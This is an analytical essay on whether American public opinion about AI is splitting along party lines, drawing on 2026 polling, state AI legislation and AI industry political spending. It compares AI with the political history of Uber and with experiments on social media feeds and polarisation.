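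The parties differ more clearly over how bad they think AI is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Independents were the most negative, at 64% unfavourable. This suggests that people don't dislike AI only because their party's leaders do, since independents should then fall between the two parties.

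Some of the difference between the parties may come from worry about work. Among employed respondents to Annenberg's survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about losing work or hours to AI. But party loyalty could also explain those answers, since a Democrat who thinks AI is Trump's project may expect worse from it.

Neither party has persuaded voters that it can handle AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between February 27 and March 3, found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Of the subjects in the poll, only Iran and the Democratic Party did worse (Fortune, 2026). In the same poll, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to deal with the consequences (The Washington Times, 2026). When Fox News asked people to choose between the parties, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and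 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

To compare how partisan AI is with other issues, Annenberg's researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump as president on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 points on the economy and 76 on both inflation and immigration. On AI, 22% of each party's supporters thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, called the relative lack of polarisation striking.

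That reading is fair, but the question mostly measures loyalty to Harris and Trump. People can prefer one of them on AI without knowing what either would do about it. When the same respondents said whether the government had regulated AI too little, the gap was 24 points, compared with 65 on the candidate question. The full results, in the first edition of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also show a gap of 66 points on lowering the cost of prescription drugs, an older issue on which the parties already have views. The one-point difference between AI and drug prices is within the margin of error, which is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

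### How an issue acquires a party

Before 2022, AI was too new and too obscure for the parties to have settled positions on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state politicians dealt with it in those years. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed four AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through committee hearings, speeches and votes.

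One argument is that a new issue becomes partisan when something connects it to an older dispute, and that four "partisan triggers" can do this: how politicians define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which established policy area the issue falls into.

Idaho's law shows how much the definition of the problem matters. In 2019 its legislature considered a bill on software that estimates whether it is safe to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the bias was theoretical, and a lawyer for the state's defence attorneys said the existing bail system was worse. The bill's Republican sponsor then shifted his emphasis from racial bias, which the parties had argued about for decades, to secret formulas, on which neither party had a position. He said the main trouble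 was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

Republican support for AI rules in Illinois depended on what the rules required. A 2019 law, passed with votes from both parties, required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess a video interview. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied entirely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment contained no penalties, but some Republicans voted against it as a burden on small businesses. The parties also differed in the survey, where 67% of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38%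 of Republicans, most of whom wanted something lighter.

Two Colorado laws show how the witnesses on an AI bill can affect whether the parties divide over it. A 2021 bill addressed discrimination against protected groups in insurers' use of AI to set prices. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against. A 2022 bill temporarily stopped the police and schools from buying more facial recognition systems. It was stricter, but six academics testified for it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. Republicans split on that bill.

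The 2022 bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators could treat it as something other than a dispute about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped to draft the Idaho bill. Those companies earn nothing from defendants whom courts release without bail, so the software threatened their business. They were a small, already organised group with a lot to lose, the kind that Olson would expect to mount effective opposition. They also pulled Republicans towards regulation. Hollywood studios or insurers that felt threatened by AI could have the same effect today, unless they become its customers.

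The survey is the weaker half of the study. Its response rate was 2%, so the 129 offices that replied were probably more interested in AI than the other 7,226. Sending more emails would not fix that if the same sort of people replied. Republicans made up 65% of the sample and 54% of all legislators, a gap that Jacobson and colleagues describe as slight. This imbalance distorts the overall results, such as the 65% who wanted to start regulating AI immediately, more than it distorts comparisons between the parties. But only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so chance alone could easily produce a 15-point difference between the parties. Where Jacobson and colleagues find no significant difference, there may still be a real one of moderate size.

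The four laws are better evidence, but they all passed. Leaving out bills that died because the parties couldn't agree makes agreement look more common than it was. Jacobson and colleagues also conclude that opportunities for agreement narrowed over time. Illinois fits that conclusion, but Colorado went from a party-line vote to a mixed one within a year. The cases support the four triggers better than they support a steady increase in partisanship.

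The triggers do help explain the polls from 2026. Opposing data centres that raise electricity bills and take farmland is not a traditional cause of either party, and opposition to them grew in both. The environment is more of a Democratic cause. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm environmental protection, although PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented concern about AI's environmental impact as common ground. A campaigner who wants Republican votes against a data centre would do better to talk about electricity bills than about the environment.

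### The companies' own politics

Clearview AI sent one witness to Colorado in 2022, but by 2026 the AI industry included some of the largest donors in American politics. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, reported that Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, had given more than 445 million dollars to Republican campaigns for the midterms. Musk had spent nearly as much on the 2024 election, which Trump won. Leading the Future, a super PAC, had raised 140 million dollars for candidates who favour AI. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and co-founders of OpenAI and the data company Palantir.

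These two sums probably had different effects on the parties. Most of Musk's spending can't be counted as AI money, because he also makes cars and rockets and has strong opinions on immigration. But all of it went to one party, so it clearly showed which side he was on. Leading the Future chose candidates for their views on AI, so its spending would have told voters less about which party was aligned with AI.

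The administration gave the companies reasons to be friendly by reversing earlier federal oversight of AI and promoting deregulation and the construction of data centres. Anthropic was the exception. Early in 2026 it refused to remove safeguards that prevent the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, according to The Washington Times (2026).

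Landymore thinks the political spending has backfired. His main evidence is a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI companies. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would cross party lines for a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

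Answers to questions like these overstate how many people will change their vote. If a quarter of one party's voters crossed over in an evenly divided state, the other party would win by 25 points, and close Senate races don't end that way. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican in November. The survey also asked about money from Wall Street, cryptocurrency companies and AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, and its sponsors say that AI money put voters off most. That comparison is more useful than the 75%, because any large donor sounds bad when a pollster asks about it alone. However, the sponsors belong to an alliance that was spending against the AI industry in the same elections.

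Candidates backed by AI money often lost in the midterms. Donors tend to spend most where a seat is in danger, so many of those they support would lose anyway. As with the advertisements about data centres, the results alone can't show whether the money hurt the candidates.

There is better evidence that an owner's politics can divide the public's view of a company. Each year the polling firm Harris and the news site Axios rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies. Tesla, Musk's car company, ranked 8th in 2021, 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025. Its cars hadn't worsened enough in four years to explain the fall. Axios (2025) linked it to Musk's political activism and noted that Republicans now thought better of Musk's companies than Democrats did. The damage may not be permanent, since *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) lists Tesla among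 the companies whose reputations improved most that year.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The same ranking offers a rough test of whether politics also explains the partisan gap over AI companies. Harris first asks people which companies come to mind without prompting. For the 2026 list, it asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 (Axios, 2026). People then rate the companies, and Harris turns the ratings into a reputation score. The gap between the parties here is the difference between two average scores, not between percentages of people, so OpenAI's 12 points can't be compared with the 12 points in Pew's question about companies.

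OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also widened. Anthropic, which was on the list for the first time, had a gap of 1 point. The average gap among the ten companies with the best reputations was 2.3 points.

John Gerzema, chief executive of the polling firm Harris, said that Democrats had viewed the big technology companies more favourably than Republicans had for a decade, but that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so the Washington Times exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats now had almost no favourable view of AI companies.

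OpenAI and Anthropic both sell chatbots and coding tools, rely on enormous data centres, and have chief executives who warn that AI will destroy jobs. If Democrats had turned against OpenAI because of AI's effects on workers or electricity bills, they should have rated Anthropic lower too. The obvious difference between the companies is their relationship with Trump, which suggests that the partisan gap has more to do with politics than with the product.

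The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is only suggestive, because two companies make a very small sample and they differ in other ways. OpenAI has gone from a non-profit laboratory to a for-profit business, which may bother Democrats more than Republicans. ChatGPT is a household name, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Researchers at Caltech found significant differences between the parties in awareness of AI companies, though not of giants such as Google and Apple. The people who rate Anthropic may mostly be those who follow technology closely, which could explain why Republicans and Democrats among them agree.

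Anthropic also has no earlier score, so its gap may always have been about 1 point, as OpenAI's was in 2024. In that case, the dispute with Trump did not change it. Some people may have rated the company before hearing of the dispute.

Party loyalty doesn't quite predict a gap of 1 point, either. If supporters simply followed their leaders, Republicans should have turned against a company that Trump had banned from government, and Democrats should have warmed to it, making Anthropic clearly more popular among Democrats. Party loyalty could still explain the gap if two effects cancelled out. Republicans may have come to like AI companies in general, giving Anthropic an advantage of perhaps 12 points with them, and the dispute may then have removed most of it. But the gap could also be 1 point if neither party had strong feelings about Anthropic, and the published scores don't show which explanation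 is right. To find out, Harris would need to have asked the same people before and after the dispute.

Anthropic ranked 15th for overall reputation and OpenAI 68th, and Axios noted that AI companies with narrower partisan gaps generally scored higher. This is partly arithmetic, because if Republicans' score for a company stays the same and Democrats' falls by 12 points, its average falls by about 6. A company can therefore look more unpopular across the country than it is when one party's supporters account for the entire decline.

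If alliances with politicians did open the gap, concentration may have contributed in a way that Hawley and Warren don't describe. Voters know the names of a few very rich owners, and the news covers which politicians they support. If the industry were spread across a thousand small firms, few people would know their owners' politics.

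## Ride-hailing: organised losers and satisfied users

Uber, like OpenAI, had a famous chief executive with links to Trump, and it did more visible harm to one group of workers, taxi drivers, than AI has done so far. Its app, launched in San Francisco in 2010, connects riders with drivers who mostly use their own cars. Uber sets the fare and keeps a share. Taxi drivers fought the company on several continents, yet for most of the 2010s supporters of the two American parties held fairly similar views of it. Uber is therefore a useful test of the critics' last premise, that hostility to a company splits society or the parties into camps.

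### What riders gained

Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated how much riders gained from UberX, Uber's cheap service. To do this they had to know how many people would still have booked at a higher price. Uber multiplies its usual fare when cars are scarce, and the app rounded the multiplier to one decimal place. A rider whose true multiplier was 1.24 saw 1.2, and one at 1.26 saw 1.3, although the weather, traffic and number of cars nearby were practically the same. If fewer people booked just above the cut-off, the price was almost certainly the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

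Using almost 50 million observations, Cohen and his colleagues estimated that UberX gave riders in four American cities a consumer surplus of $2.9 billion in 2015, about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Their rough estimate for the whole country was $6.8 billion. At $1.60 per dollar, riders in the four cities would have spent about $1.8 billion. If Uber kept its usual commission of 20 to 25%, riders gained six to eight times as much as the company took in.

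Two of the five researchers were Uber economists, as the University of Chicago noted when it announced the results. A more serious problem with the estimate is that someone who has already opened the app on a wet night has few alternatives for the next ten minutes. Without Uber, they might have booked a taxi or caught an earlier bus. ERIM's *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, a summary of research on New York that allowed for switching to taxis and public transport, puts the gain at 72 cents per dollar spent. That is less than half the earlier estimate but still a large benefit, and it was greatest where and when taxis and public transport were poor.

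Investors paid for some of this. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, so the fiercest protests against it came while it was losing money. Its founders and early backers became rich on paper, but taxi drivers would have had the same complaint otherwise.

### What drivers lost

*Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compares the change in taxi drivers' earnings after Uber entered an American metropolitan area with the change over the same period in areas it had not yet entered. Earnings fell by about 10% relative to those other areas, but the amount of work did not fall significantly. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the Oxford Martin School (2017), found that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50%. Many of these were presumably Uber drivers, whom official surveys put in the same occupation as taxi drivers.

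The economist Daniels, who also used Uber's staggered arrival across cities, later found that Uber cut employment among taxi drivers by 8.7%. The same analysis found that Uber raised employment across all industries by 5.5%, which is hard to believe of one ride-hailing company. Uber may have gone first to cities that were already growing. If so, Daniels's estimate of the taxi jobs lost is probably too low, because growth would have offset some of the loss.

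People who owned taxi licences lost much more than a tenth of their income. New York and most other large American cities issued a fixed number of taxi permits, called medallions. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, reports that the price of a New York medallion fell from about 1.3 million dollars in 2014 to around 250,000 two years later. A driver who had borrowed a million dollars to buy one then owed about four times its value.

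Uber also created a new group of workers. *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2015) found that flexible hours and the level of pay attracted people to driving. Hall worked for Uber, but drivers in other studies say similar things about the hours. But Uber treated drivers as independent contractors, who in the United States have no federal right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or a union. According to *Serfing the Net*, an academic paper on platform work, Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber must pay drivers for time spent waiting for the next fare, while Ontario's law covers only the time after a driver accepts one.

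### Who protested, and what it achieved

On June 25, 2015, thousands of French taxi drivers blocked roads to airports and railway stations. Some burned tyres and attacked cars they took to be Ubers. The drivers' main target was UberPop, which let people without a professional licence carry passengers. The government condemned the violence but moved against UberPop, and Uber suspended the service about a week later. In Buenos Aires, where Uber launched without authorisation the following spring, taxi drivers blocked main avenues for several days, according to Fortune (2017).

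Taxi drivers already had associations, which Olson would have expected to help them. Uber's drivers had grievances too, but found it far harder to act on them. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, counted many protests with fewer than 30 people, mostly against fare cuts. The largest drew just over a thousand New York drivers in the autumn of 2014. Soon afterwards, Uber stopped requiring drivers of premium cars to accept cheaper trips, but kept the fare cuts.

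Drivers also tried striking by switching off the app. This tends to defeat itself, because fewer cars mean higher fares, which bring out drivers who hadn't joined. A boycott planned before the 2016 Super Bowl in the San Francisco area was widely publicised, but few drivers took part. Collier and her colleagues add that full-time drivers with car loans and people who drove a few hours a week wanted different things.

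The best-known customer campaign against Uber began over politics. On January 28, 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped collecting passengers at Kennedy airport for an hour to protest against Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Uber then announced that it had turned off surge pricing there. Many people thought it was trying to break the strike, and they knew that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, sat on Trump's business advisory council. The hashtag #DeleteUber spread, and Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using it within days. Kalanick left the council that week. Reports of sexism inside the company revived the campaign a month later.

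Many of those customers moved to Lyft, which also used contractors and undercut taxis, so they kept using the technology despite their hostility to one company. Thelen concludes that the campaign dented Uber's market share but led to no new rules for the industry. The campaign supports the idea that a company's links with a politician can turn one party's supporters against it, as may have happened to OpenAI. But Kalanick's link with Trump lasted only weeks, so Uber's experience can't show the effects of a long alliance.

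### One company in three countries

Thelen, a political scientist at MIT, compared how the United States, Germany and Sweden received Uber. She read government documents, interviewed officials and interest groups, and coded 631 newspaper articles for the issues and people they mentioned.

| | Main dispute | Uber's opponents | Result by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Consumer choice against regulation | Taxi companies, often alone | Most cities and states adapted their rules to Uber |
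| Germany | Unfair competition and disregard for the law | National taxi associations, transport authorities and both main parties | Courts banned UberPop, and Uber kept only small services |
| Sweden | Unpaid taxes | Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities | UberPop closed, and licensed Uber drivers stayed under tighter tax rules |

In the United States, each city or state made its own decision, so Uber could win over one place and use it to put pressure on the next. If a city resisted, the state legislature sometimes overruled it. American transport agencies were often friendly, and unions took their dispute over drivers' status to the courts, where it attracted less attention. The taxi companies had few allies and a poor reputation.

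German taxi companies had the same interests, but they also had national associations to pursue them. They went to court as soon as UberPop appeared, in April 2014, and won a general ruling against it by March 2015. The speed mattered because Uber needed many drivers to offer the short waits and low prices that would attract riders. Riders in Munich faced long waits, so few people there had reason to defend the service. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles, compared with 23% of the American ones.

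Sweden had deregulated its taxis in 1990, so Uber looked like one more operator and at first met little resistance. But its payments went through the Netherlands, so the Swedish tax agency had no record of what drivers earned. Most Swedish benefits are universal and funded by taxes, so unions cared more about the lost revenue than about whether drivers counted as employees. A government commission then proposed letting Uber stay but requiring its app to report drivers' earnings.

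Thelen's comparison explains the differences well, but with only three countries it can't rule out other explanations, such as better public transport in German cities than in most American ones. Uber has also since returned to many German cities by working with licensed hire-car firms, so the German result was less permanent than it looked. Her most relevant finding for the question of division is that the main parties mostly agreed with each other in all three countries, so there was little polarisation over Uber. They agreed to accommodate it in the United States and to resist it in Germany.

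### Riders as political allies

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) attribute Uber's success in America to "platform power", which some technology firms gain from customers who depend on their service and would resent any politician who took it away. People depend just as much on their electricity company, but they feel no affection for it and want the state to restrain it. Uber's riders saw the company as an escape from expensive taxis and wanted the state to leave it alone.

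Uber made this support easy to express. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on its cars in 2015, the company added a "De Blasio" option to the app that showed riders long waits and let them complain to the city with one tap. De Blasio dropped the plan. The button got round Olson's problem because lobbying took riders almost no effort.

In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), Collier, Dubal and Carter give riders less credit. They call the result "challenger capture" because a newcomer, rather than the established industry, got the rules it wanted. They argue that riders and drivers had no independent power and that Uber represented them when their interests matched its own, which is why riders' wish for cheap trips reached city councils and drivers' wish for better pay did not. This kind of dependence is not the same as consent, because Uber chose which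 question to put to its riders.

Platform power also has limits. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, refused to replace the city's fingerprint checks on drivers with weaker rules, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than eight million dollars on the campaign. Both companies then pulled out of the city (Los Angeles Times, 2016). They came back a year later, when the state overrode Austin's rules. New York limited new ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, after several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves.

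Denmark is the clearest case of riders' support for Uber failing. The country's largest union made films in which a comic actor played "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose mother-in-law, who lives in a nursing home, explains what unpaid taxes do to the welfare state. The films had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen think the campaign worked because it led Danes to think about Uber as taxpayers and citizens instead of as customers. But they chose their cases to illustrate their argument and don't test it on a full list of disputes.

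In a 2019 lecture reported by STIAS, a South African research institute, Thelen concluded that governments must act before a company has many loyal users, or else win those users over.

### When Uber did divide the parties

Early American opinion on regulating ride-hailing shows little sign of a partisan split. Pew Research Center's *15% of American adults have used ride-hailing apps* reports a survey of 4,787 adults from late 2015. Among riders who had heard of the debate over regulation, 57% thought ride-hailing services should not have to follow the same rules as taxis, and 27% thought they should. About two-thirds of all riders were Democrats or leaned that way, and even the Democrats among them opposed taxi-style rules by 54% to 30%. These figures imply that a little over 60% of Republican riders also opposed them, a partisan gap of around ten points. Riders were young, urban and fairly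 rich, so their views may not match those of other Americans. Among everyone who knew of the debate, 42% opposed taxi-style rules and 35% favoured them.

State legislators behaved similarly. Thelen quotes a finding by Collier and her colleagues that most bills on Uber won the votes of more than 70% of the legislators in each party. Republicans liked the free market in rides, and Democrats liked a service popular with young people in cities.

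California held the largest public vote on the subject in November 2020. A state law from the year before had made it much harder for companies to treat workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep their drivers as contractors but give them minimum pay for time spent on trips and some help with health insurance. The companies spent more than 200 million dollars on the campaign, and Uber also sent messages through its app. Joe Biden, the state's Democratic Party and most unions opposed the measure.

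Proposition 22 passed with about 59% of the vote, on the day Biden won 63% in California. About ten million people voted for the measure and six million for Trump. Even if every Trump voter and every supporter of a minor candidate had voted yes, about 3.5 million Biden voters, nearly a third of his total, must have done so too. The real share was probably higher, because some Trump voters surely voted no.

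Party cues were evidently weak here, but the campaign money and the measure's wording also mattered. Its formal name was the Protect App-Based Drivers and Services Act, and some people may have voted for it to help drivers.

Republicans and Democrats differ over drivers' rights. Pew Research Center's *The State of Gig Work in 2021* found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call ride-hailing drivers employees and to want more protection for them and more regulation of the companies. In a poll for *Americans Support Stronger Labor Protections for Rideshare Drivers*, a report by the progressive group Data for Progress, 85% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported workers' right to form unions across a whole industry.

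The ten-point and 28-point partisan gaps in these polls aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed. In 2015 Pew asked about taxi rules, on which neither party had a position. The later polls were about employment and unions, which the parties have argued over for a century. Uber's business was the same in both cases, but the question determined how partisan the answers were. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found the same pattern in state AI legislation, where bills divided the parties when they touched an older dispute.

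### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed one of its cars and set it on fire. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Those protesters were angry at the federal government, and an empty car was an easy target, although some also objected that its cameras could help the police. As with the British phone masts, a few fires are weak evidence of what most people think.

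Organised opposition comes mainly from unions. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, have pressed state and city governments to require a human operator in driverless vehicles. California's legislature passed such a rule for heavy trucks in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. In New York, where taxi drivers are well organised, Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because too few legislators supported it. Hawley, a Republican, has said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. So far the dispute has caused more disagreement within each party than between them.

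Driverless taxis also threaten Uber's drivers, and Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in some cities. Those drivers once took income from taxi drivers, but both groups now have a common opponent. Uber drivers are also becoming easier to organise, since California and Massachusetts have given them a way to bargain collectively. A union with thousands of members could oppose driverless cars more effectively than 30 protesters in a car park.

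Waymo's passengers may still protect it. Polls by GrowSF, a local group friendly to technology companies, found that support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025, as more residents saw or used them. New York's legislators had no such users to consider. This fits Thelen's point about timing, although New York's stronger taxi and transport unions may explain the difference between the cities equally well.

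### How far AI resembles Uber

Like Uber, AI companies released a cheap and useful product before governments had rules for it, and users have so far gained more than the companies. Uber's history suggests that people can keep using such a product for years while its makers damage a smaller group's livelihood. Among those who lost out to Uber, the first to organise already had associations. Hollywood writers have them too, but graduates whom no employer hired do not.

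However, AI's users are less dependable allies than Uber's. In Pew's 2015 survey, 86% of riders said that ride-hailing saved time and stress, and only 3% disagreed. About half of American adults now use chatbots, but most Americans don't trust AI companies to behave responsibly. Office workers who used Uber had no reason to think the app would take their jobs, but those who use chatbots do. The same person may therefore be both a satisfied customer and a worried employee, who is much easier to turn against the company.

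Data centres also differ from ride-hailing in where their users live. Culpepper and Thelen's comparison of Uber with Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, shows why this matters. Uber's riders could vote for or against the mayor who threatened the service. Airbnb's guests lived elsewhere, so when it faced restrictions in New York, it could call on its hosts but on few customers who could vote there. Cities regulated it more strictly than Uber. A data centre has the same weakness, but more severely. Its users are spread across the world, while the people who hear its fans and see its power lines can vote in the next council election. Users would not notice if one proposed site were blocked.

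That may be why AI companies lost nearly every local vote in November 2026 while chatbots remained popular. The comparison with Uber would fit better if a state tried to restrict ChatGPT itself. OpenAI could then message its users, as Uber did in New York and California, and many people who voted against a data centre might side with the company.

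## Social media: a divisive product and distrusted companies

Uber's riders stayed loyal while taxi drivers bore the losses. Social media companies have cost few people a job, and their users pay nothing, yet most Americans now distrust them. People who worry about AI often cite social media as a warning, but they tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that the product divides its users by showing them political posts that make them angrier or more extreme. The second is that the public, or one of the parties, turned against the companies. Either could be true without the other. For example, Americans could be furious with Facebook for its handling of their private data even if nothing they read there had changed their politics.

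### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen subset of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They felt better, knew less about the news and became less polarised.

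Leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In a line of 100 people ordered from least to most polarised, that would move someone in the middle about four places towards the moderate end. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same economists joined a much larger project with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave the platform for money. They paid 27% of them 150 dollars to stay off it for the six weeks before election day, and the rest 25 dollars for one week.

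Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations among people who left either platform, but the result did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. A fall of that size would undo about a year and a half of growth in the United States, where affective polarisation has risen by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The researchers could rule out an effect on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 in either direction. People who left Facebook posted less about politics, signed fewer online petitions and knew less about recent news. The researchers suggest that the timing may explain the difference from 2018, because people also hear about politics from many other sources during a presidential campaign.

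Other teams in the project kept people on Facebook and changed what they saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users for three months. For about half of the users, the researchers cut the share of the feed that came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. This did not noticeably change any of the eight attitudes they measured, including affective polarisation. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes two more experiments that did not reduce polarisation, one that showed the newest posts first and one that removed reshared posts. Removing political advertisements for six weeks made no detectable difference either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

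One likely reason is that Facebook contains much less politics than its critics imagine. Political posts made up about 7% of the typical user's feed in 2020. Only one user in five was in a full "echo chamber", getting more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to monitor it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

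### Changing the feed on X

Two teams have since studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help, and both found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 people install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored every political post for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension spent a week moving the most hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and putting extra hostile posts near the top of others'.

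Piccardi and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Each shift is about as large as three years of the long rise in American partisan dislike. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats. But the estimates are imprecise (the 2.1 could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1), and the final measurement came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the change lasted. The study also excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics.

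This is good evidence that hostile posts polarise people, but it can't show that X's own algorithm does, because the researchers designed the changes themselves. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the real algorithm in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed, which picks and orders posts for each user, or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one.

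Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the other way did not change users' views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and they began to follow those activists. They kept following them after turning the algorithm off, so they kept seeing the posts. If the same thing happened on Facebook, turning off the algorithm in the 2020 experiments could have had no effect even though it had already influenced users.

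Neither switch affected dislike of the other party. But the rightward shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on those issues, increasing issue polarisation but not affective polarisation. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, so the split by party is tentative.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | People | Length | Affective polarisation |
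|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Account switched off | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Down 0.06 standard deviations, could be chance |
| Facebook, 2020 | Account switched off | 19,857 | 6 weeks | Down 0.03, could be chance |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No measurable change |
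| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 1 week | About 2 points out of 100, in the expected direction |

### Why an experiment can miss an effect on a whole society

All these experiments compare people who live in the same country at the same time, so they can't detect effects that social media has on everyone at once. Suppose that Americans' dislike of the other party has risen by 20 points since 2005, with 2 points coming from what each person reads on social media, 8 from politicians and television hosts who have learned to talk like the posts that spread best, and 10 from causes unrelated to social media. If researchers then pay half of a group to leave Facebook, the dislike felt by those who leave can fall by at most 2 points, because both halves still hear the same politicians and watch the same television. The researchers would correctly report an effect of 2 points,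 although social media had caused 10.

Another problem is that the Facebook experiments were short. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and six weeks away may not undo the effects. Hodler's university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. The results may also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. On average people would repost less, but in about a third of the months they would repost more, so a short experiment could easily fall in an unusual period.

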